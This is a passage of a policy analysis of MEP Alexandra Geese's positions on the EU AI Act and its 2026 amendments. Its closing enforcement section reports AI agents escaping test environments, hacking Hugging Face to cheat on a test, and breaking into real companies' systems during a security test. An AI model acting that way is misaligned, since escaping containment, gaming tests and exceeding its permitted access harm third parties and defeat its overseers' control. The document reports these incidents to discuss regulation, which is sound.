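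A company can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, and an authority can check the arithmetic. Test scores are easier to dispute, and a company can train a model to do well on a particular test. Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more computation also tend to be more capable.

Training computation becomes a less reliable way to compare models as methods change. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which did about as well as leading American models on many standard tests. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Newer models can also improve their answers by working through a problem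 at length before replying. This takes computation each time somebody asks a question, but that computation doesn't count as training.

Bitkom was therefore right that size is a poor measure of risk. This supports using a better measure, but does not by itself favour self-regulation. The negotiators also allowed the Commission to change the threshold, or to designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. How well this works depends on whether the Commission has the staff to spot models that the threshold misclassifies and the will to act on them.

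### The final vote

The member states' representatives, including those of Germany, France and Italy, approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel 2024, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*). The totals do not show how Geese voted, and no public verdict from her on the rules for general-purpose models could be found.

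The Act only partly matches the amendments she had signed. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, much like the European supervision the Greens had wanted for very large companies. Providers must document a model's energy use, another Green concern, but only for the authorities. The Act does not require an outside assessor to approve even the most capable models before release.

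## Applying and amending the Act since 2024

Geese explained her view of the finished Act most fully in April 2025, in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP*. The plan was the Commission's new programme of investment in computing power. She called the Act "an important milestone" and criticised the tendency to water it down. She also said that the EU could uphold its values if it designed and controlled the technology itself.

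### Values, control and infrastructure

She argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have values and ideologies "deeply embedded" in them. American companies control these models, and she described big technology companies as allied with President Trump. A political shift in Washington or Silicon Valley would therefore reach Europeans through the software they use. She concluded that Europe needs its own AI infrastructure as well as the Act.

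The first step is sound, because a developer chooses the texts a model learns from, the answers that training rewards and the standing instructions that accompany every question. A month after the interview, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd, but they would probably have missed a slight change of tone on European climate policy.

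But control is more a matter of degree than she suggested. Some American and Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and a European firm can retrain such a model and run it on its own machines. The retrained model still carries effects of its original training, but the original developer can no longer change the firm's copy.

Geese favoured smaller language models that use less energy and serve one field, such as health care, climate or a particular industry. She did not want Europe to imitate the US or China. Her proposal fits her concern about energy but doesn't answer her argument about values, because a small model that helps a hospital write discharge letters will not replace the general chatbots people ask about elections and migration. The German Greens have since taken up the question. GRÜN DIGITAL's *Online-Fachgespräch zu „KI made in Europe“* (2026) announced a discussion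 in September 2026 on whether Europe needs a leading model of its own or has more realistic ways to stay independent.

She also strongly supported a network of supercomputers and "gigafactories", the Commission's name for data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Small models need very little of that capacity. By the formula for training operations given earlier, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes:

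6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible figure for 2025, a thousand chips would finish the training in about 58 hours. One gigafactory could train a hundred such models at once. The two wishes are compatible if many companies and universities share the machines, as Geese proposed, or if the machines mostly run finished models for the public. Otherwise, the obvious use for so much capacity is to train the kind of giant model she did not want to copy.

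Geese called AI "a serious threat to our sustainability goals" and asked for renewable power, high efficiency standards and strict rules on water. She also placed some hope in quantum computing, but it is too far from running language models to help with the data centres Europe is building now. Her party has been less cautious. *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* (Krüger and Schulze, 2026) reported that the party's December 2026 congress supported spending €100 billion of EU money on AI infrastructure, and that critics failed to attach ecological conditions.

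Geese wanted the EU to give European cloud companies a clear preference, because she did not trust American ones to obey European environmental law or to protect data from foreign governments. That would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, but its data centres still run mostly on chips from Nvidia, which is also American. To pay for all this, she wanted a common European capital market and tighter regulation of online advertising, so that European advertisers would finance less of Google's and Meta's AI development.

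Two months later, Parliament's industry committee adopted a report on technological sovereignty that Geese had negotiated for her group. She said in Greens/EFA's *Quote from MEP Alexandra Geese* (2025) that Europe's economy, public services and democracy rely on "digital infrastructures we neither build nor control".

She also wanted European companies to be able to implement the AI Act easily. This is compatible with her opposition to weakening it, as long as companies get clear guidance and technical standards. The two aims conflict when the guidance arrives late or narrows the law it is supposed to explain. A few weeks before the interview, the Act's negotiators had accused the Commission of narrowing the law through its guidance.

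### The code of practice

Outside experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models on behalf of the AI Office. Under the first two drafts, providers of the most capable models were to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, from March 2025, listed risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes only "for potential consideration", according to Fortune. A company could have followed that draft without testing whether its model discriminated.

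On 25 March eight of the Act's negotiators protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Benifei, Hahn, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, along with Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish Council presidency. Geese did not sign, but she had not been a negotiator, so her absence does not indicate that she disagreed. *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (DutchNews, 2025) quoted the sharpest Green comment, from van Sparrentak: "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary."

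The negotiators pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They accused the drafters of merging two separate steps. The first is to decide whether a model is capable or widespread enough for the strict rules to apply. If it is, the second step requires its provider to assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those that have little to do with exceptional capability.

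The definition also partly supports the other side, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A less capable model can also mark down female job applicants, so discrimination is arguably not specific to the most capable models. But a recital names discrimination and disinformation among its examples of systemic risk, and legislators would hardly have included them if companies could ignore them. The negotiators had the better reading, although their own wording left room for the dispute.

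The final code of July 2025 included part of what they wanted. Providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the only dangers they must all assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, accepted the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

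### The letter on the digital omnibus

In November 2025 Geese and nine other Greens/EFA members defended the Act in more detail in a letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025). They objected to the Commission's plan, revealed in a leaked draft, to amend several digital laws at once through a "digital omnibus".

One of their objections was to the Commission's proposal to drop a public registration requirement. Under the Act, a company whose software serves a high-risk field may decide that its product is harmless enough to be exempt from the strict rules, but it must record that decision in an EU database. Without the record, a regulator would have had to guess which companies had exempted themselves before it could ask them why.

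The signatories also opposed postponing the high-risk rules, even though the technical standards, which translate duties such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests a company can run, were late. The signatories argued that a delay would reward whoever had slowed the standards down and remove the pressure to finish them. Their point about incentives is fair, but a missed deadline would have harmed companies that had no part in writing the standards.

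They warned against narrowing the definition of personal data, which could let a data broker who knows only someone's cookie number claim that the GDPR does not apply. But they accepted clearer guidelines and "targeted clarifications" where duties overlap, which is close to Geese's position in April. In Greens/EFA's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published six days later, van Sparrentak suggested a single Digital Enforcement Agency for the largest companies.

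### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November and put the changes to the AI Act in a separate regulation, the AI Omnibus. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the governments adopted it on 29 June, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. The table compares the letter's objections with the result, drawing on EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight other organisations, and on Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026).

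| Change the letter opposed | Result |
|---|---|
| No registration for systems that companies declare not to be high-risk | Registration stays, but with less public information |
| Weaker rules on training staff to understand AI | Weakened: companies must support such training, no longer ensure a sufficient level |
| Less reporting of energy use | Reporting stays |
| Weaker assessments of the effects on fundamental rights | Assessments stay, but may refer to data protection assessments |
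| Later dates for high-risk systems | Adopted |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market before the rules for them start may be exempt from some duties unless their makers modify them substantially. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid work that a competitor launching in January 2028 has to do, and EDRi fears that companies will rush out products to get the exemption.

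AI in machines now has to comply only with machinery safety law, which the Commission is to supplement so that protection stays equivalent. The German government had pushed for broader exemptions. EDRi objects that machinery law covers accidents and was not written to deal with bias or the surveillance of workers. The gap is probably smaller than this objection suggests, because software that monitors or evaluates workers is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which the machinery change does not affect.

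The new ban on nudifiers covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It followed a scandal involving Grok, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A provider can still offer an image generator with adequate safeguards. EDRi supported the aim but feared that a provider might become liable whenever someone got around them. It also complained that legislators had bypassed the Act's procedure for adding bans.

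The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose AI models largely unchanged. It centralised supervision of certain general-purpose AI systems in the AI Office. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark AI-made content in machine-readable form.

This outcome fits badly with one claim in the letter Geese signed, that deregulation would make things easier for dominant companies from outside the EU. The rules aimed most directly at OpenAI and Google survived, while the machinery exemption covers a sector where German firms are strong. American companies also sell high-risk software and benefit from the delay, but European industry had its own reasons to want the Omnibus.

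### The arguments over the Omnibus

Companies' best argument for the delay was that they could not plan for rules whose technical details did not exist yet. A small manufacturer might pay for tests in 2026 and learn a year later that the official standard required different ones. Arba Kokalari, who had tried to delete Geese's paragraph on public code in 2020, was now one of Parliament's two rapporteurs. She said in Parliament's announcement of the vote that they were "pressing the pause button". McNamara, the other rapporteur, stressed that the Act's structure was intact.

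Bitkom (2026) welcomed the extra time and the end of double testing for machines, and wanted the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. The Omnibus also extends some of the relief for small firms to companies with up to 749 employees. This is the kind of easier compliance Geese had asked for, if mid-sized firms need it. EDRi does not accept that they do, because a company of 700 people can build surveillance software as dangerous as a large company's.

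EDRi objected mainly to the precedent. It argued that if companies can have rules reopened before they apply, each deadline becomes another chance to lobby, and firms that prepared early have wasted their money. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the Act overregulated but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She and EDRi agree that delaying the duties does not make them simpler.

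The Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. Without such data, an employer can hardly check whether its software rejects too many applicants from a minority. EDRi objects that the provision will spread sensitive data through AI development. Geese could have supported the provision because she had campaigned against automated discrimination, or opposed it because she had signed the letter defending the GDPR.

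Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, most of them from groups on the right. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Greens/EFA said in the debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" but welcomed the nudifier ban. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 35 Greens/EFA votes for, 2 against and 9 abstentions, with 7 members not voting. Rejecting the deal would have meant losing the ban and having the high-risk rules take effect within seven weeks, before the standards were finished. The group totals do not show how Geese voted, and there is no traceable statement from her on the final text.

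Eight days after the vote, the American radio host Egberto Willies published an interview with her, *European MP Alexandra Geese* (2026). His written summary mixes her points with his own commentary, so it is a guide to her themes but not her wording. By his account, she described AI as a source of power and wanted enforceable protection for creators whose work AI companies use for training. A local newspaper may know that a company copied its articles, but it cannot afford to fight Google in court. The Act helps such a newspaper only a little, because it requires companies to have a copyright policy and summarize their training data but not to pay for the work they use.

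### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the EU market, and impose the Act's fines. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The Commission has since sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers.

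The first hard cases came from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing passwords it believed were within the test's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes similar incidents reported by Anthropic. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May escape in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

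It is unclear how far the AI Office's powers reach in such cases. The Commission says that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run. However, the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have reached no consensus on whether this exception covers a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment but did not. The power to withdraw a model is also of little use against a model the company never released.

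The question matters less for models that a company already sells in Europe. Even there, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its maker has solved the problem, which would at least address the cause. Benifei thinks that the AI Office has enough legal power but lacks money, expertise and political backing. He told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that he also wants new rules on who pays for the damage, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive.

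In September, von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, Soares reported, but a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Geese has made no traceable comment on the incidents or the Commission's response. Other Greens have been more visible. Lagodinsky was a speaker at an October discussion on AI "out of control", announced in Notz's *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“* (2026). Later that month, the Greens in the German parliament called for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026).
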